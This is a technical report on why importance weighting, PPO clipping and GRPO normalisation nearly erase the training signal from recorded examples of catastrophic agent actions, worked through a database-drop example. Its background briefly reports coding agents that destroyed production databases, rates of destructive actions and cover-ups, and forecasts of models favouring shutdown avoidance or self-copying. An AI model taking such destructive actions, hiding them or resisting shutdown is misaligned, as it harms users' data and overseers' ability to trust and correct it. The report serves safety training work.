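# How importance ratios and PPO clipping remove the training signal from off-policy negative examples

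## Background: learning from catastrophic actions the agent does not take

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions with a reward, then making high-reward actions more probable and low-reward actions less probable. Developers use it to make language-model agents, which run commands and edit files for users, more capable and to stop them from doing damage. Catastrophic actions are those that cause severe or irreversible harm, such as deleting a production database, the live database that a company's customers depend on.

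The most common reinforcement learning algorithms learn from actions that the model itself has just taken. A reasonably good agent hardly ever takes catastrophic actions, so these algorithms get few chances to learn from them. Developers can supply recorded examples from elsewhere, but standard methods then multiply each example by an importance ratio, which is the action's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under whatever produced the recording. For a catastrophic action this ratio is close to zero, so the example has almost no effect. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of the best-known of these algorithms, adds a rule called clipping that removes the remaining effect.

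### Why an agent's own attempts leave out the worst mistakes

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes a Cursor coding agent that wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the model Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data.

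Such events are rare. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog article about OpenAI's preview documentation for GPT-5.6, reports that the rate of destructive behaviour in internal simulation was 0.019% (about 1 in 5,300) for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003% (about 1 in 33,000) for the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions. *Claude Code*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports an even lower rate for another kind of misbehaviour, with clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts.

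A rollout is one attempt at a task by the model in training. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-million chance of taking a catastrophic action at some decision, and the rollouts in a training run reach that decision 10,000 times. The chance that the data contains at least one example of the catastrophic action is about 1%. A developer would need about three million visits to that decision for a 95% chance of at least one example. Without an example, the update contains no term for the action, and its probability changes only as a side effect of what the model learns about other actions.

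A model makes far more decisions in deployment than in training or testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can behave safely in a small beta test but reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Over a billion visits, an action with a one-in-a-million probability would happen about a thousand times. Their method estimates the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the largest of these probabilities to predict the risk across up to a thousand times more queries than the developer tested. A developer may therefore have good reason to expect a failure that has not yet appeared in any rollout.

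One remedy is to train the model in situations where the mistake is no longer rare. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made while they were working. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during training, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. The model's own rollouts could then supply examples of both good and bad behaviour.

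How often an agent fails depends heavily on the situation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test that plants user changes and data in the agent's path. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect. These scores and the simulation rates above measure different things, but failures are clearly much more common in the planted situations. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, from the same set of notes on Mythos Preview, reports destructive rates of 18–25% for that model when testers had prefilled part of the transcript, and 40–48% for the earlier Opus 4.6.

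Constructed situations help only if the agent makes mistakes in them often enough to sample. Some mistakes stay rare even in states where they are possible, and trying them in the real environment is not a solution. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point more generally, using the examples of robots that cannot safely crash thousands of times and medical systems that cannot try arbitrary treatments. A sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, prevents the harm from dropping a database but does not make the agent drop it more often.

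The remaining source of examples is recorded data: the log of a real incident, the output of an older or weaker model, transcripts from a red team (people who try to provoke failures), or an ordinary transcript to which an engineer has added the bad command by hand. Each record contains a state, the action that followed, and a judgement of how bad the action was.

### Policies, rewards and the REINFORCE update

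A policy assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$. The current policy $\pi$ is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$. For a language model, the state is the text so far, including the user's request and any output from tools. An action can be a single token (a word or piece of a word) or a longer stretch of text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that many implementations treat a whole response as one action. The running example below treats a whole command as one action.

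The model assigns each action a number called a logit, $z_a$, and the softmax turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits also have no lower bound, so a logit can keep falling as its probability approaches zero.

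A reward $R_t$ is the score for step $t$, and the return is the sum of rewards from that step onward:

$$G_t = R_t + \gamma R_{t+1} + \gamma^2 R_{t+2} + \dots$$

The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards; Lambert gives 1, meaning no discount, as the usual setting when developers train language models on human feedback. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the expected return from $s$ when the policy picks the action. The advantage is the difference:

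$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

An action's advantage measures how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average in that state, so the advantages of all actions in a state, weighted by the policy's probabilities, sum to zero.

REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method, and the later algorithms elaborate on it. After the model takes action $a$ in state $s$, REINFORCE changes the parameters by

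$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, A(s,a) \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more probable. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. In practice, algorithms estimate the advantage by subtracting a baseline, such as an estimate of $V(s)$, from the observed return. This makes individual updates less noisy, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) shows that it leaves the average update unchanged.

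When actions are sampled from $\pi$, REINFORCE updates on average follow the gradient of expected return, the quantity the developer wants to increase. If the actions come from elsewhere, the updates are averaged over the wrong distribution, so they generally don't follow this gradient.

### Correcting for data from another policy

The behaviour policy, $\mu(a \mid s)$, is whatever produced the recorded data. Murphy's examples are earlier trials, parallel workers running with different parameters, and human demonstrators; red teams and edited transcripts also count. An off-policy negative example is a recorded action that has a negative advantage and came from a policy other than the current one.

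The importance ratio compares the two policies on one recorded action:

$$r = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}$$

Its justification is a short identity. For any quantity $f(a)$ that depends on the action,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[f(a)] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) f(a) = \sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}\, f(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}[r\, f(a)]$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $\mu(a \mid s)$, so an average over the current policy's actions equals an average over the behaviour policy's actions if each action is weighted by $r$. The identity requires $\mu$ to give nonzero probability to every action that $\pi$ might take, a condition Murphy states for whole trajectories. If a red team never asks the user for confirmation, for instance, no reweighting of its data can recover the value of asking. The identity still holds when $\mu$ often takes an action that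 $\pi$ almost never takes, because the small ratio reduces that action's weight to match its probability under $\pi$.

Putting the REINFORCE term in place of $f$ gives the off-policy policy gradient:

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{data},\; a \sim \mu}\big[\, r \, A(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

This is an approximation. The ratio corrects the action probabilities in each state, but the states are still weighted by how often they occur in the recordings. Murphy's derivation also drops the term for how $Q$ changes with the policy.

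The correction is usually mild in PPO. The algorithm collects a batch of rollouts, takes a few gradient steps on it, and then collects a new one, so the behaviour policy is the same model a few steps earlier. Lambert notes that the ratio equals 1 at the first step on each batch and then drifts. Recordings from a very different source can make training unstable even with the ratio in place. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reports that training runs on hard problems became unstable and rewards collapsed after the researchers added importance-weighted solutions from an earlier model to the current model's own rollouts. The paper attributes this to forced updates on token sequences that were very unlikely under the current policy. Those sequences were solutions to be learned, so the result does not carry over directly to examples the model should avoid.

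### The running example

A user has asked an agent to migrate a database to a new structure. The agent has full access to the production system. In this state, it has four possible actions.

| Action | Probability under π | Logit | Expected number in 1,000,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up, then migrate | 0.70 | 0 | 700,000 |
| Ask the user | 0.25 | −1.03 | 250,000 |
| Run a read-only check | 0.049999 | −2.64 | 49,999 |
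| Drop the production database | 0.000001 | −13.46 | 1 |

Since only differences between logits matter, the table sets the first one to 0 and measures the others from it.

The recorded data come from a behaviour policy that drops the database half the time, so $\mu = 0.5$ for that action. Its importance ratio is

$$r = \frac{0.000001}{0.5} = 0.000002$$

and its advantage is $A = -1$. The identity is easy to check on these numbers. A million draws from the behaviour policy contain about 500,000 database drops. Each counts as 0.000002 of an example, so together they count as one, which is what a million draws from the current policy would contain.

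The exact value of 0.5 matters little. If an engineer had written the command into the transcript, so that it appeared with certainty, $\mu$ would be 1 and the ratio would be 0.000001. The ratio would be near 1 only if the source dropped the database about once in a million decisions, and then it would produce examples no more often than the agent's own rollouts. Developers use a red team or a worse model because it takes the bad action often, but this makes $\mu$ large, and since $\mu$ is the denominator, the ratio is small.

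If a developer trains the current policy on one of these recorded drops, the effect depends on how the algorithm treats the importance ratio.

With PPO clipping, the example produces no gradient. For an action with negative advantage, PPO stops the update once the ratio falls past a bound somewhat below 1. Lambert explains that this avoids further suppressing an action that training has already discouraged. The recorded drop has a ratio of 0.000002, so it is past the bound before training on it begins, even though no update has ever discouraged it. *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (2025), which trains an agent to operate mobile apps from off-policy data, applies a PPO-like cut-off only when the advantage is negative.

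With plain importance weighting and no clipping, there is a gradient, but its weight is $r \times A = -0.000002$. Truncated methods such as V-trace cap the ratio from above, which changes nothing here because the ratio is far below the cap.

If the developer leaves the ratio out, the weight is the full −1, which is 500,000 times larger. Each pass through the data then pushes the logit of the recorded drop down at nearly full strength, however improbable that action has already become. With enough repetition, this can damage the model's behaviour on everything else.

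## Why the gradient of expected reward is tiny for an action the policy avoids

The exact gradient of expected reward with respect to the database drop's logit is −0.000001. It is this small because the derivative of the softmax includes the action's own probability as a factor. Computing it takes no recorded data and no importance ratio, so the weight of −0.000002 on a recorded drop is not a defect of the ratio.

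### The softmax gradient

Treat the running example as a single decision in which dropping the database scores −1 and the other three actions score 0. The expected reward is

$$J = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, R(b)$$

Raising the logit $z_a$ raises the numerator of $\pi(a \mid s)$, and it also raises the denominator that all the actions share. The derivative of the softmax contains both effects:

$$\frac{\partial \pi(b \mid s)}{\partial z_a} = \pi(b \mid s)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[b = a] - \pi(a \mid s)\big)$$

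Here $\mathbf{1}[b = a]$ is 1 when $b$ and $a$ are the same action and 0 otherwise. Substituting this into the derivative of $J$ gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a \mid s) R(a) - \pi(a \mid s) \sum_b \pi(b \mid s) R(b) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\big(R(a) - J\big) = \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)$$

A task with many decisions adds one factor, the state's visitation weight $d(s)$, which measures how often the policy reaches that state:

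$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_{s,a}} = d(s)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)$$

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves the discounted version, which has a constant $1/(1-\gamma)$ in front. An agent's session is closer to an undiscounted task of finite length. For such tasks, $d(s)$ is the expected number of visits to the state per attempt, as in *Beyond Stationarity* (Klein, Weissmann and Döring, 2023).

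In the running example, $d(s)$ is 1, so the gradient on the drop's logit is $1 \times 0.000001 \times (-1) = -0.000001$. With a learning rate of 1, each step of exact gradient ascent lowers the logit by at most 0.000001. Halving the drop's probability would take more than 600,000 steps, and halving it again would take about twice as many.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal et al., 2019) splits the gradient on a logit into $\pi(a \mid s)$ times the gradient on the probability itself, which has no factor of $\pi$. Adding 0.001 to the probability of the drop lowers expected reward by about 0.001, whatever the starting probability. The gradient on the logit is tiny because the logit barely affects the probability when that probability is near zero. Lowering the logit by a full unit there reduces the probability by only 0.00000063.

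In a language model the logits all depend on the same parameters, so the table of separate logits is a simplification. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound for the full model. For a given input, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the reward's standard deviation, which is 0.001 in the running example. The constant depends on the length of the output and on how sensitive the logits are to the parameters. The same bound holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates. Adam, the usual optimiser, does not fix this, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and an input with such a small standard deviation of reward still contributes almost nothing to that gradient.

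The gradient can be tiny whether the policy is good or bad. With the rewards above, the gradient on the drop's logit is $-p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the drop's probability. Its magnitude is largest at $p = 0.5$, and it equals about −0.000001 both for an agent that drops the database once in a million decisions and for one that refrains once in a million. In three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, Razin and colleagues found many inputs like the second case, where nearly all the model's outputs got the same poor score and reinforcement learning did little to improve it. It worked better to start with supervised finetuning, which trains the model to imitate example outputs. On some datasets, finetuning on 1% of the inputs let the later reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after finetuning on all of them.

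### Importance weighting has the same average

Each recorded drop contributes $r \times A = -0.000002$ to the gradient for the drop's logit. The behaviour policy drops the database in half of its decisions, so the average contribution is −0.000001. (The other recorded actions add about a millionth of that.) This matches the exact gradient, as follows from the identity behind the importance ratio.

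An estimator is unbiased if its average equals the quantity it estimates. Every unbiased estimator of this gradient therefore averages −0.000001, regardless of which policy supplied the data or how the developer reweights it. The signal is small because of the objective, which is expected reward as a function of the logits. A method that makes larger updates on average must either use a different objective or turn the gradient into a step by a different rule.

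Recordings can, however, make up for a state that the agent seldom reaches. Suppose only one session in 10,000 reaches the migration decision, so $d(s)$ is 0.0001. The on-policy gradient then falls to −0.0000000001 per session. A dataset made up entirely of migration decisions gives the state a weight of 1 and brings the gradient back to −0.000001, since the usual ratio corrects only the action probabilities. The gradient is still multiplied by $\pi(a \mid s)$.

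### Where the small ratio helps

For measuring how often the agent drops the database, the small ratio is an advantage. Let $p = 0.000001$ be the probability to estimate. On-policy, each decision yields a 1 if the agent drops the database and a 0 otherwise, with variance

$$p(1-p) \approx 10^{-6}$$

With data from the behaviour policy, each decision yields $r = 0.000002$ half the time and 0 the other half, with variance

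$$0.5 \times (2 \times 10^{-6})^2 - (10^{-6})^2 = 10^{-12}$$

The reweighted estimate has a millionth of the on-policy estimate's variance. To get a typical error of 10%, a developer would need about 100 million on-policy decisions but only 100 recorded ones. Because the advantage is −1, the two estimates of the gradient on the drop's logit have almost exactly the same variances.

Engineers use this technique to estimate how often safety-critical systems fail. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) calculate that plain sampling needs $10^{11}$ samples to estimate a one-in-a-billion failure to within 10%. The best possible source of samples produces only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs naturally, and its estimate has zero variance. In the running example, an engineer creates such a source by writing the drop command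 into the transcript, because every record then has a ratio of exactly 0.000001.

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested importance sampling on a trained agent that crosses a small grid and fails about four times in a thousand. Plain sampling took 19,306 episodes on average to reach a stable estimate, and the paper's importance-sampling method took 552. The method reweights the environment's behaviour rather than the agent's actions, but the principle is the same.

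Corso and colleagues warn that a badly chosen source of data increases the variance of the estimate. If a red team backs up the database in 0.1% of its decisions and the agent does so in 70%, each recorded backup has a ratio of 700, and a few records can dominate the estimate. V-trace caps the ratio to limit this variance.

The technique also needs examples of the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study how often random inputs make a model produce a particular token. Their importance-sampling methods search for inputs that trigger it, and will probably estimate zero if they find none. Wu and Hilton therefore also fit a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculate the probability from that. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same problem for probabilities between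 $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, where plain sampling is infeasible.

A developer who already has the drop command on record can find the probability of that exact text more easily, by running the model over it once. But a command usually has many equivalent wordings. Jones and colleagues had this problem with instructions for making a dangerous gas, where the probability of one sentence left out every paraphrase of it.

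Importance sampling replaces a very noisy estimate of the gradient with an accurate one, but the update is still tiny because the gradient itself is only −0.000001.

### Raising the penalty

If the reward for dropping the database is $-P$ instead of −1, the advantage is almost exactly $-P$ and the gradient on the drop's logit is $-0.000001 \times P$. A penalty of a million therefore restores a gradient of about −1. This is a legitimate change to the objective that makes one lost database count as much as a million units of ordinary reward. The gradient still shrinks as training succeeds, and is −0.001 once the drop's probability has fallen to one in a billion.

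How well this works depends on the data. On-policy, nearly every batch contains no drop, so the penalty has no effect until a drop occurs and contributes −1,000,000 at once. In the recorded data, each drop contributes $0.000002 \times (-1{,}000{,}000) = -2$, and half the decisions are drops, so the contributions average −1 per decision and vary little between batches. The small ratio offsets the large penalty, provided that nothing else in the algorithm interferes.

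Many current algorithms cancel the size of the penalty. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is widely used for training language models, samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt. It computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, and this division cancels the penalty's size. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the division is meant to make advantages comparable between prompts whose rewards have different ranges.

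Take a group in which one response drops the database and earns $-P$, while the other $G - 1$ responses earn 0. The mean is $-P/G$, so the bad response lies below it by

$$P - \frac{P}{G} = \frac{P(G-1)}{G}$$

and each of the others lies above it by $P/G$. The variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{G}\left[\frac{P^2(G-1)^2}{G^2} + (G-1)\frac{P^2}{G^2}\right] = \frac{P^2(G-1)}{G^2}$$

so the standard deviation is $P\sqrt{G-1}/G$. Dividing gives the advantage of the bad response:

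$$A = -\frac{P(G-1)/G}{P\sqrt{G-1}/G} = -\sqrt{G-1}$$

The advantage does not depend on $P$. For $G = 16$ it is $-\sqrt{15} = -3.87$, and each of the other responses gets +0.26. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derive the general formula for groups with two reward values. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are good, each bad one gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G - 1$ instead of $G$. A single bad response then gets $-(G-1)/\sqrt{G}$, or −3.75 for $G = 16$.

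About 16 groups in a million contain a drop, and GRPO averages over the 16 responses in a group, so the average gradient with respect to the drop's logit is 0.000001 × (−3.87).

| Penalty for a drop | Average gradient with raw advantages | GRPO advantage of the one bad response, G = 16 | Average gradient with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.000001 | −3.87 | −0.0000039 |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | −3.87 | −0.0000039 |
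| 1,000,000 | −1 | −3.87 | −0.0000039 |

Adding a recorded drop to every group solves the shortage of examples, but the importance ratio of 0.000002 then shrinks the drop's advantage of −3.87 to almost zero. The result is again the same however large the penalty is.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows the cancellation in practice, with a small bonus instead of a large penalty. Wang trained language-model agents with GRPO on simulated household tasks and gave them a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, the bonus accounted for most of the variation in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation scaled its small differences up into large advantages. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9, with no consistent difference between bonus coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In all three runs, the agents ended up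 predicting well but completing at most 1% of their tasks. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

The cancellation is complete only when a single term accounts for nearly all the variation within the group. If the other 15 responses also differ, with some completing the migration and earning 1, a larger penalty changes the update by shrinking the differences between their advantages. The bad response's advantage stays close to −3.87. With a penalty of a million, the standard deviation is about 242,000, so the gap between a successful response and an unsuccessful one shrinks to 0.000004. The agent then learns to avoid the drop but learns almost nothing about the task from that group.

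*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) expresses the constraint as a fixed total. With the sample standard deviation, the squared advantages in any group with unequal rewards add up to $G - 1$. Normalising over a whole batch loosens the limit but does not remove it, because one normalised value among $n$ can be at most $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$, about 14 for 200 values.

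A developer who wants the penalty's size to matter has to skip the division by the group's standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* calculates that this makes advantages nearly three times smaller in groups of eight and up to ten times smaller in groups of 64 to 128, which is a trivial reduction when the penalty is a million.

### The natural policy gradient

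The factor $\pi(a \mid s)$ can also disappear without any change to the rewards. Ordinary gradient ascent measures the length of a step by how far the logits move. Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, proposed following the steepest direction according to the structure of the parameter space instead. The method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the parameters changes the policy's probabilities:

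$$F = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)^{\top}\big]$$

For a single softmax decision, the entries of $F$ work out so that applying $F$ to any list of numbers $x_a$ gives

$$(Fx)_a = \pi(a \mid s)\Big(x_a - \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, x_b\Big)$$

The natural gradient is the list $x$ for which this equals the ordinary gradient, $\pi(a \mid s) A(s,a)$. Setting $x_a = A(s,a)$ works, because the advantages average to zero under the policy and the sum vanishes. Agarwal and colleagues prove the general result for a table of softmax logits. Every logit changes by

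$$\Delta z_{s,a} = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\, A(s,a)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Neither the action's probability nor the state's visitation weight appears.

With a learning rate of 1, one natural gradient step on a single decision lowers the drop's logit from −13.46 to −14.46 and its probability from 0.000001 to 0.00000037. Seven steps bring the probability below one in a billion. Ordinary gradient ascent with the same learning rate would need roughly 500 million steps.

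Both methods have the same objective and the same best policy, so the size of the ordinary gradient depends partly on the choice of coordinates. But eliminating the drop raises expected reward by 0.000001 in any coordinates, however few steps it takes.

The result also assumes that the developer knows the advantage of every action, including those the agent never tries. If the gradient and the Fisher matrix both come from rollouts with no drops, neither contains any real information about the drop's logit, and inverting the matrix cannot add it. Recorded examples could provide the missing advantage, but the exact matrix for a large language model is far too big to invert, and a step that changes one logit also changes others through the shared parameters. The natural gradient shows that a full-sized push is compatible with maximising expected reward, but it does not provide a ready way to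 apply one to a language model.

### Is one in a million low enough?

On one view, the gradient should be near zero. An agent that drops the database once in a million decisions loses, on average, only a millionth of a unit of reward per decision, so training effort is more useful elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues note that a gradient can be small because the policy is near-optimal or because it seldom visits good states. In the running example, the first reason applies.

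Penalising an unlikely action over many updates can also make a model's outputs less varied. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren et al., 2025) shows that when training penalises an unlikely token, the token that was already most likely gains the most. In the running example, 70% of the upward push goes to backing up and migrating, and only 5% to the read-only check. Peng and colleagues therefore add extra penalties only where the wrong token is the model's first choice.

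Few developers would call a policy near-optimal if it lost about 100 production databases over 100 million decisions. That is an objection to the reward of −1, which scores a lost database about the same as an ordinary failed task. A penalty that reflected the damage would enlarge the gradient to match, unless the algorithm normalised the increase away.

The probability of one in a million also applies to only one state. It may be much higher in other contexts, as the destructive rates of 18–48% in prefilled transcripts suggest. Suppose that one context in a thousand raises the probability to 1%. Over 100 million decisions, those contexts produce 1,000 drops and all the others together produce about 100. The gradient per visit is also about 10,000 times larger in those contexts, so ordinary training works much better there if the developer can find them.

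Jones and colleagues offer evidence that probabilities do vary in this way. They compute the risk over $n$ queries as

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that query $i$ produces the unwanted behaviour. Much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. In their tests on harmful chemical and biological instructions, though, the total was sometimes high when no single query had a high probability, which is the situation in the running example.

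To extrapolate from the worst queries, they converted each probability to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it. With 900 test queries and a simulated deployment of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true worst-case probability. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a range of system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast how often prompts in a larger set would make the misaligned answer the more likely one, using test sets in which no prompt had done so. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of about ten, while a simpler statistical model was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

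These results support the claim that a behaviour absent from testing can be common in some part of deployment. They don't show that further training on the recorded drop would help there. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and they did not train the models to see whether lowering a probability in one context lowers it in others. The case for making an already improbable action even less likely depends heavily on that kind of transfer.

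The two views also differ over the developer's goal. If the goal is to maximise expected reward with an advantage of −1, the tiny gradient is correct. A developer may instead want the probability below one in a billion, so that 100 million decisions produce fewer than 0.1 drops on average. Losses with a target level express that goal directly.

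## PPO clipping, case by case

With a penalty of a million, each recorded drop contributes −2 to the gradient under plain importance weighting, but under standard PPO it contributes exactly zero regardless of the penalty's size.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced clipping so that a developer could take many gradient steps on one batch of rollouts without changing the policy too much. They tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, although the second average is negative only because of one task. Researchers disagree about how much of PPO's stability comes from the clip. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, cite later studies that attribute most of it to other implementation details.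 *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) calls the benefits of clipping poorly understood in theory, and proves a limit on how many samples a simplified clipped PPO needs.

### Advantage and ratio: the six cases

PPO maximises the average, over the actions in the batch, of

$$\min\big(rA,\; \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function returns $r$ if $r$ lies between the two bounds, and the nearer bound otherwise. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the bounds are 0.8 and 1.2. The denominator of $r$ is normally the probability under the behaviour policy, the copy of the model that collected the batch.

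Training does not change $\mu$, so $\nabla_\theta r = r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Where the minimum is $rA$, the gradient is $rA\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$, as in plain importance weighting. Where the minimum is a bound times $A$, it is constant, so its gradient is zero. The last column of the table gives the coefficient of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient weight |
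|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | −2 | −1.2 | −2 | −2 |

A good action loses its gradient only when its ratio is above 1.2, and a bad action only when its ratio is below 0.8. Schulman and colleagues take the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms so that a change in the ratio is ignored only when it would improve the objective. If training has made a bad action more likely, the gradient remains and can make the action less likely again.

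### Bad actions with a ratio below 0.8

For the recorded drop, $r = 0.000002$ and $A = -1$. The unclipped term is −0.000002 and the clipped term is $0.8 \times (-1) = -0.8$. The minimum is −0.8, which does not depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient is exactly zero.

*Beyond Importance Sampling* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gets this case backwards. It says that the unclipped term is the minimum, so the gradient survives and corrects excessive shrinkage. The clipped term is the minimum, because −0.8 is less than −0.000002. This is an easy mistake to make if you compare the sizes of the two terms and forget their signs. A surviving gradient would also make the shrinkage worse, because it would push the probability of a bad action further down. A summary table in the same paper gives PPO zero weight everywhere outside the bounds, which is right for this case but wrong for the two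 cases in which PPO keeps the gradient. Lambert and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* both state the rule correctly.

Raising the penalty multiplies the unclipped and clipped terms by the same number. With a penalty of a million, they become −2 and −800,000, and the minimum is still the clipped term, which is a constant. The logged value of the objective would drop sharply, but the policy would receive no gradient from the example.

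The importance ratio for the drop reaches 0.8 only when $\pi = 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, so the agent would have to drop the database in 40% of its decisions before training on this recording would discourage the drop. If an engineer had written the command into the transcript, so that $\mu = 1$, the threshold would be 80%.

The rule suits ordinary PPO, where every ratio starts at 1 and falls below 0.8 only through training on the batch. The recorded drop's ratio starts below 0.8, but the clip applies in the same way.

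Colletti and Holzinger describe the same rule as a penalty on moving away from the old policy. They prove that PPO's gradient equals the gradient of

$$rA + \beta \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\beta$ is $-rA$ for an example that PPO clips and zero for every other example, and training treats $\beta$ as a fixed number at each step. For the recorded drop, $\beta$ is 0.000002. The penalty pulls the drop's log-probability up exactly as hard as the advantage pushes it down. On five simulated locomotion tasks the two versions of the algorithm gave identical average returns, 2,193 on the Ant task for example. A penalty with one fixed coefficient for all examples scored 16 there.

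Their formula also allows softer rules, in which $\beta$ rises gradually as the ratio leaves the bounds or depends on how old the data is. They leave these for future work. For the recorded drop, a softer rule could recover very little, since even $\beta = 0$ leaves a weight of only −0.000002. Removing the clip helps only if the penalty is also very large.

### Changing the denominator

*Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) separates two purposes of the policy in PPO's denominator. One is to correct for where the data came from, which requires the behaviour policy. The other is to limit how fast the trained policy changes, for which any recent copy of the model can serve. This report calls the policy in the denominator the anchor policy, since a developer can choose one that did not produce the data.

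When the true behaviour policy is the anchor, the recorded drop never contributes to the training signal. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025) adds solutions from a stronger model to a weaker model's training and puts the stronger model's probability in the denominator of the importance ratio. It notes that these ratios tend to be smaller than those for the weaker model's own rollouts.

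Suppose the developer instead uses a fresh copy of the current model as the anchor. Both probabilities are then 0.000001, so the ratio is 1 and the recorded drop has its full weight of −1. It keeps contributing until its probability has fallen by about a fifth, when the ratio reaches 0.8 and the clip stops the gradient. Refreshing the copy resets the ratio to 1. If each pass lowers the probability by 20%, the number of passes needed to go from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$ is

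$$n = \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln 0.8} \approx 31$$

This assumes small steps, because the clip acts only after a step has moved the ratio past the bound and does not limit the size of that step. With a learning rate of 1 on the logits, the first step would cut the probability by 63%, and about seven refreshed passes would be enough.

Refreshing the anchor limits how fast the drop's probability is pushed down, but not how far. After another 31 passes the probability would be $10^{-12}$, and the logit would still be falling. The update also no longer follows the gradient of expected reward. Half the recorded decisions are drops, so the update to the drop's logit averages about −0.5 per decision, while the exact gradient is −0.000001.

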